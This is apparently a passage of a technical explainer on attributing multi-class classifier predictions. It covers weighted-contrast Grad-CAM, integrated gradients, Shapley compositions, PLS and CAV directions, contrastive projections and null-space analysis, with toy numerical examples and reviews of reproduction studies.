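The weights α_s are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the toy example they are 0.87 for foxhound and 0.13 for cat. Differentiating the log-odds formula gives the expression in brackets. The gradient of log p_t is the gradient of p_t divided by p_t, so it equals (1 − p_t) times the same expression. *ECSEL* (2026) derives an equivalent form of the softmax gradient for a different kind of classifier. In that form, a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits.

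Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call the bracket the weighted contrast. They define it for any method that produces one map φ_s per class:

weighted contrast = φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s·φ_s

Computing this directly requires one map for each of the K classes. But if a method is linear in the gradient, as Grad-CAM is without its final clipping step, applying it to p_t gives the same map, up to a positive factor, in a single backward pass.

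The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is at most 0.25 and falls towards zero as the network becomes certain. At p_t = 0.999 it is about 0.001. Because it multiplies every feature's attribution equally, it doesn't change the ranking of features within one image, and rescaling a heatmap removes it. In an average over many images, however, it gives the most confident predictions almost no weight.

It can also cause a numerical error. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_t rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. If a program computes the slope as p_t(1 − p_t), the result is then zero and the target's own term disappears. The program may still subtract the rivals' terms, so the map no longer shows the weighted contrast. Using the log-odds directly avoids both problems.

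With two classes, the only rival has α = 1, and the bracket becomes ∇z_1 − ∇z_2. The log-odds then equal the margin, and the gradients of the probability and log-probability differ from the margin's gradient only in scale. The choice of target therefore seldom causes trouble in two-class models, but in a softmax with two separate logits, the gradient of z_1 alone can still point in a different direction from the gradient of the margin.

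### Why small changes and full removal rank the features differently

In the toy photograph, dog shape gets a weighted contrast of 3 − 0.87 × 3 = 0.39, because it supports the foxhound, the main rival, as strongly as it supports the beagle. Small size gets 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.93, because it supports the beagle and counts against the foxhound. The cat-like face gets −0.13 × 0.6 = −0.08.

These numbers add up to 1.25, but the log-odds are only 0.86. The difference of 0.39 is the entropy of the weights, −Σ α_s log α_s, because the log-sum-exp of any set of logits equals their α-weighted average plus this entropy. The entropy is zero if a single rival holds all the weight, and reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) if the rivals are equally probable. For an ImageNet classifier that maximum is 6.9, so the attributions can add up to far more than the log-odds they are supposed to divide.

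Removing the features one at a time ranks dog shape above small size, although the weighted contrast of dog shape is less than half that of small size. Setting dog shape to zero lowers the beagle probability from 0.70 to 0.40, while setting small size to zero lowers it to 0.48.

The reversal happens because the weights α depend on the features. In the original photograph, the foxhound is the main rival, and dog shape does not separate the beagle from it. As dog shape decreases, both dog logits fall equally while the cat logit stays at 0.6. Below a dog shape of about 0.37, the cat becomes the stronger rival, and at zero its weight has risen from 0.13 to 0.75. The slope of the log-odds with respect to dog shape is three times the cat's weight, so it rises from 0.39 to 2.25. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.25, more than three times the drop predicted by the initial slope. Decreasing small size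 changes the weights little. The foxhound remains the main rival throughout, and the log-odds fall by 0.95, close to the predicted 0.93.

Both rankings are valid. The weighted contrast describes small changes around the photograph, where the close competitor matters most. Removing a feature entirely moves the representation to a different part of latent space, where a class that hardly mattered before may score highest. With many classes, more of them could overtake the others in this way, so gradients predict the effects of removal less reliably than they do with two.

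### Margins between groups of classes

Some questions concern several classes at once, such as why the network saw a dog at all. Since the probabilities of separate classes add up, a group G has the probability Σ_{k∈G} p_k, and its logit is the log-sum-exp of its members' logits:

z_G = log Σ_{k∈G} exp(z_k)

The difference between two such group logits is the log of the ratio of the groups' probabilities, just as for single classes. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) use this definition to explain predictions by first contrasting groups of classes that the network tends to confuse, then contrasting the classes inside each group.

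One example photograph contains two instruments. ResNet-50 gave cello 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. The first stage separates the bowed instruments, whose evidence is on the right of the image, from the plucked ones, whose evidence is on the left. Within the bowed group, the lower part of the body supports cello over violin, and the middle of the strings supports violin over cello. Contrasting cello with all four other classes at once mixes evidence about where the instrument is with evidence about which instrument it is.

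The toy classifier allows an exact version of this separation. Beagle's probability is the probability of a dog, 0.961, times the probability of beagle given a dog, 0.731. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability attributions split into two parts:

| Part of log p_b | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog rather than cat | 0.116 | 0.009 | −0.023 |
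| Beagle, given a dog | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Total | 0.116 | 0.278 | −0.023 |

Dog shape acts only in the first stage, and small size acts almost only in the second. Xie and colleagues subtract one map from another, set negative values to zero, and confine the second stage to regions that the first stage highlighted, so their maps are not exact sums of this kind. These steps make the maps easier to read but discard the evidence against each class.

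### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang illustrate the problem with a photograph. A network gave it probabilities of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross, two similar seabirds. They made a Grad-CAM map from the albatross logit and blurred the parts of the photograph where the map was negative. If those parts had been evidence against albatross, its probability should have risen, but it fell to 0.013. When they repeated the test with a map made from the weighted contrast, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

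*Why Not Other Classes?* reports two larger tests, both of which Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. One test used nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each pixel was shifted slightly in the direction of its attribution's sign, and the test measured the change in the target class's logit, its probability and the accuracy. Shifts based on the weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy most, while changes in the logit did not match changes in accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this pattern. In their results, shifts based on the weighted contrast or the contrast with the single strongest rival raised probability and accuracy, whereas shifts based on the logit gradient or the mean contrast raised the logit.

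This result follows almost directly from the mathematics. For small changes with a fixed limit per pixel, a quantity rises fastest when the changes follow the signs of its gradient. The weighted contrast has the same signs as the gradient of the probability, so following it should raise the probability most. Eriksson and colleagues also call the outcome expected. The test shows that logits and probabilities can respond differently to the same change, but it gives little independent evidence that one map explains the network better than another.

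The reproduction uncovered several errors in the description of this test:

- The limit on the pixel changes was 0.003, not the printed 0.001, as Eriksson and colleagues learned from Wang and Wang.
- The printed update takes every step from the gradient at the original image. Ten small steps would then add up to one large step, so extra iterations would make no difference. The corrected formula recomputes the gradient each time.
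- The printed bounds swap the minimum and the maximum, so they do not enforce the limit. The step sizes enforce it anyway, but pixels close to black or white could leave the valid range.

The reproduction seems to contain its own slip. Its formula for the mean contrast subtracts the sum of the other classes' gradients, while Wang and Wang first divide that sum by K − 1. In the toy example, dog shape would get 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Eriksson and colleagues later mention a "tiny scaling factor", so their code probably included the division.

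The second test used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fine-tuned on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For the two most probable classes of each photograph, the experimenters made a Grad-CAM map, kept only the regions with positive values (or only those with negative values) and blurred the rest. Their score was the relative probability exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)), which leaves out all other classes. They used only photographs in which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues also made sure that both kinds of map altered the same number of pixels. Their averages were:

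| Class explained | Regions kept | Before | Logit map | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | Positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most probable | Negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | Positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up | Negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The runner-up shows the difference most clearly. Keeping the positive regions of its logit map still left it behind the other class on average, but keeping those of the weighted map put it well ahead. Keeping the *negative* regions of the logit map raised its relative probability, when it should have lowered it. Wang and Wang reported similar figures for the runner-up's positive regions: 0.290 before, 0.406 with the logit map and 0.776 with the weighted map. On four other collections of similar classes (aircraft, dishes, flowers and cars), their weighted maps reached 0.805 to 0.888 and their logit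 maps 0.539 to 0.669.

The blurring test is better evidence than the pixel test because blurring whole regions is a much larger change than a gradient describes, although removing parts of an image has its own problems. Neither team reports blurring results for a map of the margin between the two classes, which might do equally well because the score depends only on that margin. Wang and Wang compare such maps with their own only in example images. They correctly argue that margin maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other and miss evidence for the third class, but neither point affects this score.

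The advantage also depends on having a close rival. In photographs where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave the top class a probability of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that subtracting the rivals' average changes little in these cases because the many weak rivals' maps largely cancel when added together, and because maps for classes with higher logits are stronger to begin with.

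Eriksson and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to extend the method. With XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, the runner-up's relative probability reached 0.504 with logits and 0.785 with the weighted contrast. The extension to FullGrad, which adds contributions from the network's biases to those from the input, failed. They had removed FullGrad's absolute-value step so that it could show evidence both for and against a class, but every map came out entirely negative. They left FullGrad out of the blurring test because there were no positive regions to keep. The maps looked reasonable only after normalization, which in effect chooses a new zero point. A contrast between classes therefore does not guarantee that zero on a map separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

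Grad-CAM maps for vision transformers were mostly meaningless, with or without the contrast. Tracing the attention weights back to the image worked better. The contrast then added detail when two dishes, such as pad thai and rice, had similar probabilities.

Wang and Wang found that maps based on logits locate the object better, while maps based on probabilities show what separates the classes. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that attributions depend on the choice of output, which makes comparisons between attribution methods less reliable.

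Software often selects logits or probabilities as the output to explain without notifying the user. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually end at the logits, so standard tools explain logits even when they use methods designed for probabilities.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient misses changes in the weights α because it looks at only one point. Integrated gradients, a method that applies to any differentiable network, follows a straight path from a baseline input x', such as a black image, to the actual input x. For an explanation target F, the attribution to feature i is:

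(x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + τ(x − x')) / ∂x_i dτ

The integral averages the slope along the path as τ goes from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), the whole rise from the baseline, so a confident prediction doesn't make them vanish.

With a zero baseline, the toy classifier starts at equal probabilities of 1/3, and the beagle probability rises by 0.369. Four ways of attributing this probability give:

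| Method | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.195 | −0.016 | 0.261 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.202 | −0.042 | 0.369 |
| Shapley values | 0.222 | 0.194 | −0.047 | 0.369 |
| Drop when removed alone | 0.298 | 0.224 | −0.012 | 0.510 |

Near the baseline, cat is as likely an alternative as foxhound, so the dog-shape feature receives attribution there. Its resulting attribution lies between the values given by the plain gradient and by full removal.

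If the target is a margin and the features are the entries of h, the path doesn't affect the result, because a linear layer has constant slopes. Integrated gradients then return the products of weights and features, which are 0, 1 and 0 for beagle against foxhound. The path matters when nonlinear layers lie between the features and the logits. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses integrated gradients in this setting, attributing the margin between two classes to learned concepts in an earlier layer.

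The table also shows that, for integrated gradients, the weighted contrast is not equivalent to explaining the probability. Wang and Wang extend the equivalence to this method by citing a theorem that, in networks without biases whose hidden units use ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal gradient × input. The theorem applies to the logits, which double when the input doubles, but not to the probabilities, which do not scale this way. In the toy classifier, which has no biases, the weighted contrast is 0.39, 0.93 and −0.08, but integrated gradients of the probability give dog shape and small size nearly equal credit.

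### Shapley values and the sum over classes

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To apply them to a prediction, one treats the features as players, adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. In the toy example, adding dog shape first raises the beagle probability from 0.333 to 0.488, a gain of 0.155. Adding it last raises the probability from 0.404 to 0.703, a gain of 0.298. The average gain over all six orders is 0.222, which is the Shapley value of dog shape.

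In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024), three properties single out this average:

- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that make the same difference to every set of other features receive the same value.
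- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point.

The usual version draws a missing feature's values from the data and starts from the average prediction. The toy example sets missing features to zero instead.

Repeating the calculation for each class gives nine values:

| Class | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
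| Beagle | 0.222 | 0.194 | −0.047 | 0.369 |
| Foxhound | 0.137 | −0.179 | −0.033 | −0.075 |
| Cat | −0.359 | −0.016 | 0.080 | −0.295 |

Each column sums to zero, apart from rounding, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after each feature enters, so any gain for one class is matched by losses for others. A positive value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is evidence for that class in particular. Dog shape has a positive value for the beagle only because the cat loses 0.359 and the two dogs share the gain. Gradients and integrated gradients of probabilities also sum to zero across classes, but those of logits or log-odds need not.

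Dog shape has a Shapley value of 0.222 for the beagle and 0.137 for the foxhound, even though it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and so never changes their ratio. When small size has already made the beagle more probable, that multiplication adds more to the beagle's probability than to the foxhound's. Shapley values of probabilities measure these absolute gains, but the choice between two classes depends on ratios, so the beagle's larger value does not mean that dog shape favours the beagle.

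Noé and colleagues object to the alternative of computing Shapley values for the log-odds of each class against the rest, because the intermediate steps are then no longer probability distributions. In the toy example, each class starts with log-odds of −0.69, a probability of 1/3. Adding the Shapley values for dog shape (0.94 for beagle, 0.68 for foxhound and −3.00 for cat) and converting back to probabilities gives 0.56, 0.50 and 0.02. Each is a valid probability for its class against the rest, but the classifier could not output all three together because they add up to 1.08.

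### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues instead give each feature a whole probability distribution, which they call a Shapley composition. They use a geometry that the statistician John Aitchison developed for proportions, such as the share of each mineral in a rock. In this geometry, "adding" two distributions means multiplying their matching entries and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The uniform distribution acts as zero. Under the softmax, this addition corresponds to adding logits, and the rescaling removes any constant added to every class's logit.

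Shapley compositions average each feature's contributions over all orders, just as ordinary Shapley values do, but with this kind of addition. Noé and colleagues prove that nothing else satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in the Aitchison geometry. In the toy classifier, they are easy to compute because the features add to the logits independently:

| Feature | Beagle | Foxhound | Cat | Length |
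|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog shape | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 2.45 |
| Small size | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.71 |
| Cat-like face | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.477 | 0.49 |

Multiplying the three rows entry by entry and rescaling gives the prediction, (0.703, 0.259, 0.039). The row for dog shape now has equal entries for the two breeds, as it should. For a linear final layer, however, the compositions contain the same information as the contributions under the class-mean convention. Taking the logarithm of each row and subtracting the mean of the logarithms recovers those contributions, which are 1, 1 and −2 for dog shape. The method is more useful when the features interact, because it then extends the class-mean convention to any model that outputs probabilities.

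Noé and colleagues rank features by the length in the last column, which is the distance that a feature moves the prediction in the Aitchison geometry. In a model that sorts iris flowers into three species, the lengths for one flower were 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The direction of the movement also matters. Petal length moved the prediction almost at right angles to the direction of one species, *virginica*, so it hardly affected that species' share.

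Length counts the log-ratio of every pair of classes equally, however improbable both are. This makes it a worse measure of importance as the number of classes grows. In an ImageNet classifier, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the predicted class. A feature could have a large length just because it changes the relative probabilities of hundreds of classes that the classifier had no chance of predicting.

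Plotting also becomes harder with more classes. Three classes fit in a plane and four in a three-dimensional plot, but for ten handwritten digits Noé and colleagues had to select a few dimensions at a time. Each dimension, called a balance, compares two groups of classes through the geometric means of their probabilities, whereas the group margin, based on log-sum-exp, compares their total probabilities. Before scaling, the balance of the two dogs against the cat is the average dog logit minus the cat logit, or 2.4. Small size contributes nothing to this balance because its effects on the two breeds cancel, but it contributes 0.23 of the group margin of 3.21. The group margin is the right measure for whether the animal is a dog, since one very probable breed is enough to make "dog" probable.

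Noé and colleagues describe their experiments as simple proofs of concept. The method needs more computation as the number of features grows, and their estimation procedure assumes independent features. In one example, they reduced the 64 pixels of each digit to six features. Neighbouring pixels in photographs badly violate the independence assumption, and the method has not yet been tested on large image classifiers.

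### Surrogate models with one column per class

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, a widely used method, hides random subsets of the input's features, such as words or image regions, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model's weights are the attributions. LIME needs a new model for every input, and hiding random subsets often leaves too little of the input for the network to repeat its original prediction.

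Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, train one neural network, the explainer, to produce the weights for any input. Their method, AIM, returns a matrix W with one row per feature and one column per class. It trains three networks together:

1. A selector gives each feature of the input a probability of being important. Random draws from these probabilities decide which features stay visible, recorded as a list z of ones and zeros.
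2. The original classifier labels the partly hidden input. The explainer adds up the rows of W for the visible features and applies a softmax. Its loss is the cross-entropy between this output and the classifier's label.
3. A third network tries to predict the classifier's label for the complete input from the visible features alone. Its loss pushes the selector to keep features that preserve the original prediction.

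During training, a smooth approximation replaces the ones and zeros so that gradients can pass through the random draws. A further penalty favours matrices with few large rows or columns. The randomness helps when there are many classes because different subsets lead the classifier to different labels, which gives the explainer examples of several classes around a single input.

To explain a prediction, Vo and colleagues pick the features with the largest weights in the predicted class's column. These weights have the same ambiguity as single logits, because the training labels cannot determine the column's absolute level. Only the penalty and the form of the explainer determine it. Subtracting one column from another would avoid the problem.

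A second limitation is that AIM's main loss uses only the classifier's top class for each altered input, not the probabilities. In the toy photograph, the beagle scores higher than the foxhound whenever small size is visible, and the two breeds tie when it is hidden, so no subset of the three features makes foxhound the sole winner. If ties went to the beagle, the explainer would never receive a foxhound label for this photograph, even though the classifier gives foxhound a probability of 0.26. Training the explainer on all the class probabilities would preserve this information.

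## From one latent direction to several

Attribution methods divide a chosen output among predefined features. Another way to study a classifier is to search latent space for directions that correlate with a class or a nameable property, then look at the images that lie far along them. One direction may be enough for two classes, but with K classes the same tools yield up to K − 1 independent directions, and often none of them corresponds to a single class.

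### Four ways to find one direction

Suppose a researcher has collected latent vectors from many photographs of two classes. The simplest direction is the difference of class means, μ_1 − μ_2, where μ_k is the average latent vector of class k. The researcher can also train a linear probe to tell the two classes apart and use its weight vector as the direction.

A concept activation vector (CAV) applies the same idea to a named property, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. The researcher gathers examples with and without the property, trains a linear classifier to separate them, and uses its weights as the CAV.

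Partial least squares (PLS) looks for the unit vector u along which the position u·h has the largest covariance with the class label. If the label y is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, and a share π of the examples belongs to class 1, then:

Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)(μ_1 − μ_2)

The covariance of u·h with y is u·Cov(h, y), which is largest when u points along μ_1 − μ_2. The first PLS component of a two-class problem is therefore the difference of means. (Programs that first rescale each entry of h to unit variance return the difference of the rescaled means.)

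Tell Me Why, a software library from 2026, bases its explanation on this axis. It trains an image classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs each image from its latent vector. It then computes eleven hand-designed scores per image, such as brightness, redness and symmetry, and correlates each score with the image's position along the first PLS component. A bar chart shows the scores ranked by squared correlation. In the library's *Classification Interpretation* guide, the example classifier sorts faces into male and female. Redness and brightness rank highest, while symmetry and the contrast around the eyes have squared correlations close to zero.

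The guide is right to call this ranking a "hypothesis from alignment statistics". The library computes the axis from the class labels, so an axis exists whenever the class means differ, whether or not the classifier uses it. Brightness, for example, may correlate with class without the classifier using it. The guide also takes a flat trend line to mean that the model is probably not using the cue, but a suppressor variable would also produce a flat line.

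The library accepts only binary targets. Before turning to more classes, it helps to see why the four tools can disagree even with two.

### A probe's weights and the signal it reads

The difference of means is the average difference between the latent vectors of two classes. It can point in a different direction from a probe's weights, which are trained to tell the classes apart as well as possible.

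A probe can give weight to suppressor variables, which are uncorrelated with the class but help cancel noise in other variables. If x_1 = s + d and x_2 = d, where s is the class signal and d is unrelated noise, the best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting x_2 from x_1 leaves only s. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against reading classifier weights as a map of where a function sits. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

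In their second example, the irrelevant feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the informative feature alone.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and they recover the signal's direction, which they call the activation pattern, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

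a ∝ Σ_x w

Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's output. In the first example, if s has variance S and d has variance D, the entries are (S + D) − D = S for x_1 and D − D = 0 for x_2. The pattern is (S, 0), which correctly shows that only x_1 contains the signal.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies this remedy to concept activation vectors (CAVs). Its pattern-based CAV is the covariance of the latent vector with the concept label, divided by the label's variance. For a binary label, this is again the difference of means.

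They tested it on image collections in which they controlled the concept. They stamped a time on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated artificial birds of ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a wing or beak. They then made pairs of images with and without the concept and measured how the latent vector changed between them. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the direction of this change than the weights of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The weights were better at detecting the concept, as expected.

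The alignment test favours the pattern-based CAV by design, because the average movement over matched pairs is itself a difference of means. Two applications give more independent evidence. The first is TCAV, which measures how often the class score rises after a small step along the concept direction. A value of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. Since each artificial bird's class depends on one part, the value for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave values as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while weight-based CAVs did so in only one.

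In the second application, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks to ignore the concept direction. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the attribution fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 0.54 with the best weight-based CAV. In ResNet-18, the correction raised accuracy on stamped images from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76.

A difference of means also captures traits that tend to occur with the concept. If timestamps occur mostly on photographs of melanomas, the average difference between photographs with and without timestamps includes other traits of melanomas. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts and handling labels with more than two values to future work.

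Like any method that explains a single logit, TCAV doesn't show whether a feature distinguishes one class from another. In the toy classifier, beagle and foxhound would both get a TCAV value of 1 for dog shape. Replacing the logit with the margin between the two classes solves this, because the slope of the margin along a direction v in the last layer is (w_a − w_b)·v, which is zero for dog shape.

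### PLS with more than two classes

For K classes, the label becomes a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The covariance between h and this one-hot label is a matrix with one column per class. If π_k is the share of examples in class k and μ is the mean of all examples, column k is:

π_k(μ_k − μ)

The columns add up to zero because μ is the weighted average of the class means, so the matrix has rank at most K − 1. In its simplest form, PLS applies a singular value decomposition to this matrix, which produces perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures its covariance with the labels. With two classes, the two columns are opposites, which leaves a single direction.

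With three classes, there may be two equally good directions. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally frequent and have means (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3). These points form a triangle with equal sides of about 3.46, and their overall mean is (0, 0). The covariance matrix is one third of:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Vertical | 0 | √3 | −√3 |

The rows are perpendicular, and the squares in each add up to 6. Both singular values are therefore √6/3, or about 0.82, and every direction in the plane has the same covariance with the labels. The choice of axis changes the picture completely:

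| Axis | Position of A | Position of B | Position of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Vertical | 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 30° above horizontal | 1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The horizontal axis makes B and C look identical. The vertical axis puts A between B and C, and the tilted axis puts B between A and C. Three distinct points on a line can't all be the same distance from each other, so no single axis can show that the three classes are equally far apart.

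In real data, small fluctuations in the sample would break the tie. The first component would be horizontal if A's mean were (2.1, 0) and vertical if it were (1.9, 0). A multi-class version of Tell Me Why that kept only the first component could therefore rank a property that separates B from C at the top or near the bottom, depending on how the tie broke. The plane spanned by both components is stable, so it would be safer to measure how well a property can be predicted from the position in the whole plane.

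Such ties are a realistic concern because class means tend to become equally spaced late in training (neural collapse). Unequal class sizes cause a different distortion. Each column contains the factor π_k, so a rare class has little influence on the first component even if its mean lies far from the others.

### Discriminant analysis, one-against-rest probes and pairwise directions

PLS considers only the class means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account the spread within classes. It models each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Under this model, the true class probabilities follow a softmax with weight vectors w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k, and the direction that best separates a from b is:

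Σ⁻¹(μ_a − μ_b)

Suppose each class in the triangle has variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The difference between the means of A and B is (3, −1.73), but the LDA direction is (0.75, −1.73), because LDA gives less weight to differences along the axis where each class varies more. LDA ranks axes by the ratio of the variance between class means to the variance within classes. This ratio is 0.5 for the horizontal axis and 2 for the vertical one, so the tie disappears. If the spread within classes were the same in every direction, the tie would remain. LDA also has at most K − 1 axes.

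One-against-rest probing gives each of K classes its own direction by training K linear probes, each of which separates one class from all the others combined. A probe can miss an informative feature when the other classes lie on both sides of the target class. Suppose three equally frequent classes have the same spread and means of −1, 0 and 1 on a single latent feature x. For the middle class, the mean of the others is also 0, so the probe learns a weight of about 0, which makes x look uninformative about that class even though it isn't.

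A softmax with logits −2x, 1 and 2x assigns all three means to the correct classes. The middle class has a weight of 0, so it has no direction of its own, but it does have a direction relative to each neighbour.

The pairwise directions w_a − w_b capture these relations, and those from the network's final layer are exact. They all lie in the class subspace, which has at most K − 1 dimensions. In the toy classifier, subtracting the beagle-foxhound direction, (0, 2, 0), from the beagle-cat direction, (3, 1, −3), gives the foxhound-cat direction, (3, −1, −3).

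| Tool | Directions for K classes | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | Up to K − 1 axes | How the class means differ |
| LDA | Up to K − 1 axes | How to separate clouds of the same shape |
| One-against-rest probes | K weight vectors | How to detect each class among the rest |
| Final-layer differences | K(K − 1)/2 within the class subspace | What the network's margins depend on |

The final-layer differences are still weights, so a large entry may serve to cancel noise. To turn the weights of several outputs into patterns, Haufe and colleagues use:

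A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹

Here the columns of W are the weight vectors, and Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The formula requires linearly independent outputs, so for a softmax one would use up to K − 1 margins instead of all the pairs. Margins often share a class. For example, photographs of beagles raise both the beagle-foxhound and the beagle-cat margins. Without the last factor in the formula, the pattern for one margin would include features that belong to the other.

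### Keeping only the contrast between two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use the pairwise direction to explain why a text classifier chose one class over another. For target a and foil b, they set u = w_a − w_b and replace the latent vector with its projection onto u:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

The projection keeps only the component along u and sets everything perpendicular to u to zero. It does not keep the whole plane spanned by w_a and w_b, or the rest of the class subspace.

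For beagle against foxhound, the projection changes the toy vector from (1, 0.5, 0.2) to (0, 0.5, 0) and the three logits from 3.5, 2.5 and 0.6 to 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The difference between the beagle and foxhound logits stays at 1, but both logits change. Jacovi and colleagues write that the discarded directions do not influence these two logits, which is strictly true only of their difference. The probability of cat rises from 0.04 to 0.31 because the projection removes the evidence that separates dogs from cats.

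Their score avoids this side effect by comparing only the two classes. It is the change in p_a / (p_a + p_b) when they remove a feature from the input or from h. This ratio depends only on the margin, which the projection preserves, so projecting after the removal does not change the score. Removing the feature and reading off the margin directly would give the same numbers.

The method removes a word by masking it. To remove an abstract concept, it trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from the latent representation h, and repeats until linear probes can no longer detect the concept. Both procedures were applied to RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned for each task. In an initial check on a model trained on texts with inserted words that gave away the class, the method ranked those words and the matching foils highest.

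The first task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Models for this task often predict entailment when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Removing this overlap concept lowered the relative probability of entailment by 0.433 against neutral but by only 0.006 against contradiction, so the model used overlap to rule out neutral. To test negation, Jacovi and colleagues rewrote sentences by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning. Here the score for contradiction was instead higher against entailment (0.195) than against neutral (0.051).

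The second task was to identify a person's profession, out of 27, from a short biography. Removing gender had its largest effect on distinguishing paralegals from attorneys, with a score of 0.804. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The next pair, professors and teachers, scored only 0.225. Average accuracy, or a single score per class, would not show that the model relies on gender mainly to separate similar professions with different proportions of men and women.

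The size of the effect is less certain. When Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns instead, the score for paralegal against attorney was about 0.105. Deleting every direction that predicts gender may also delete information about the profession, because the two are correlated in this collection. Masking leaves other clues to gender in the text. Attorney is the most affected foil for paralegal under both procedures, but their estimates of how much the model depends on gender differ almost eightfold.

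### What lies outside the class subspace

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that future work could handle several foils by projecting onto a larger subspace. Projecting h onto the whole class subspace preserves every margin and therefore every probability. ResNet-50 has 2,048 latent features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its class subspace has at most 999 dimensions, and the remaining dimensions, at least 1,049 of them, have no effect on the predicted probabilities.

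In *Make it SING*, a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask what information these unused dimensions contain. They define the null space slightly more narrowly, as the directions that leave every logit unchanged. In the toy classifier, adding (1, 0, 1) to h raises all three logits by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This direction is therefore outside the class subspace but not in their null space. The two definitions differ by at most one dimension, and they agree if the class weight vectors sum to zero.

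The method, SING, has four steps:

1. A singular value decomposition of the final layer's weight matrix separates the null space from the directions that affect the logits.
2. A linear map, fitted by regression, translates h into the space of CLIP, a model that places images and matching captions close together.
3. The null-space part of h is set to zero, which produces a second latent vector with the same logits.
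4. The translations of the two vectors are compared. The image score is the angle between them. The attribute score is the change in their angle to a caption such as "an image of a jellyfish".

Yadid and colleagues want a classifier to have a high image score and a low attribute score for the correct class. Its null space would then contain information about things like background and colour, which should not affect the class, but little about the class itself. They compared five ImageNet networks using 10,000 latent vectors from each. DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, had the best ratio of the two scores, and ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, had the worst. DinoViT's attribute scores were typically below 1°, while ResNet-50's were larger and varied by class, with porcupine and sports car among the highest. Attribute scores below about 3° correspond to barely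 visible changes in the images the researchers generated as illustrations.

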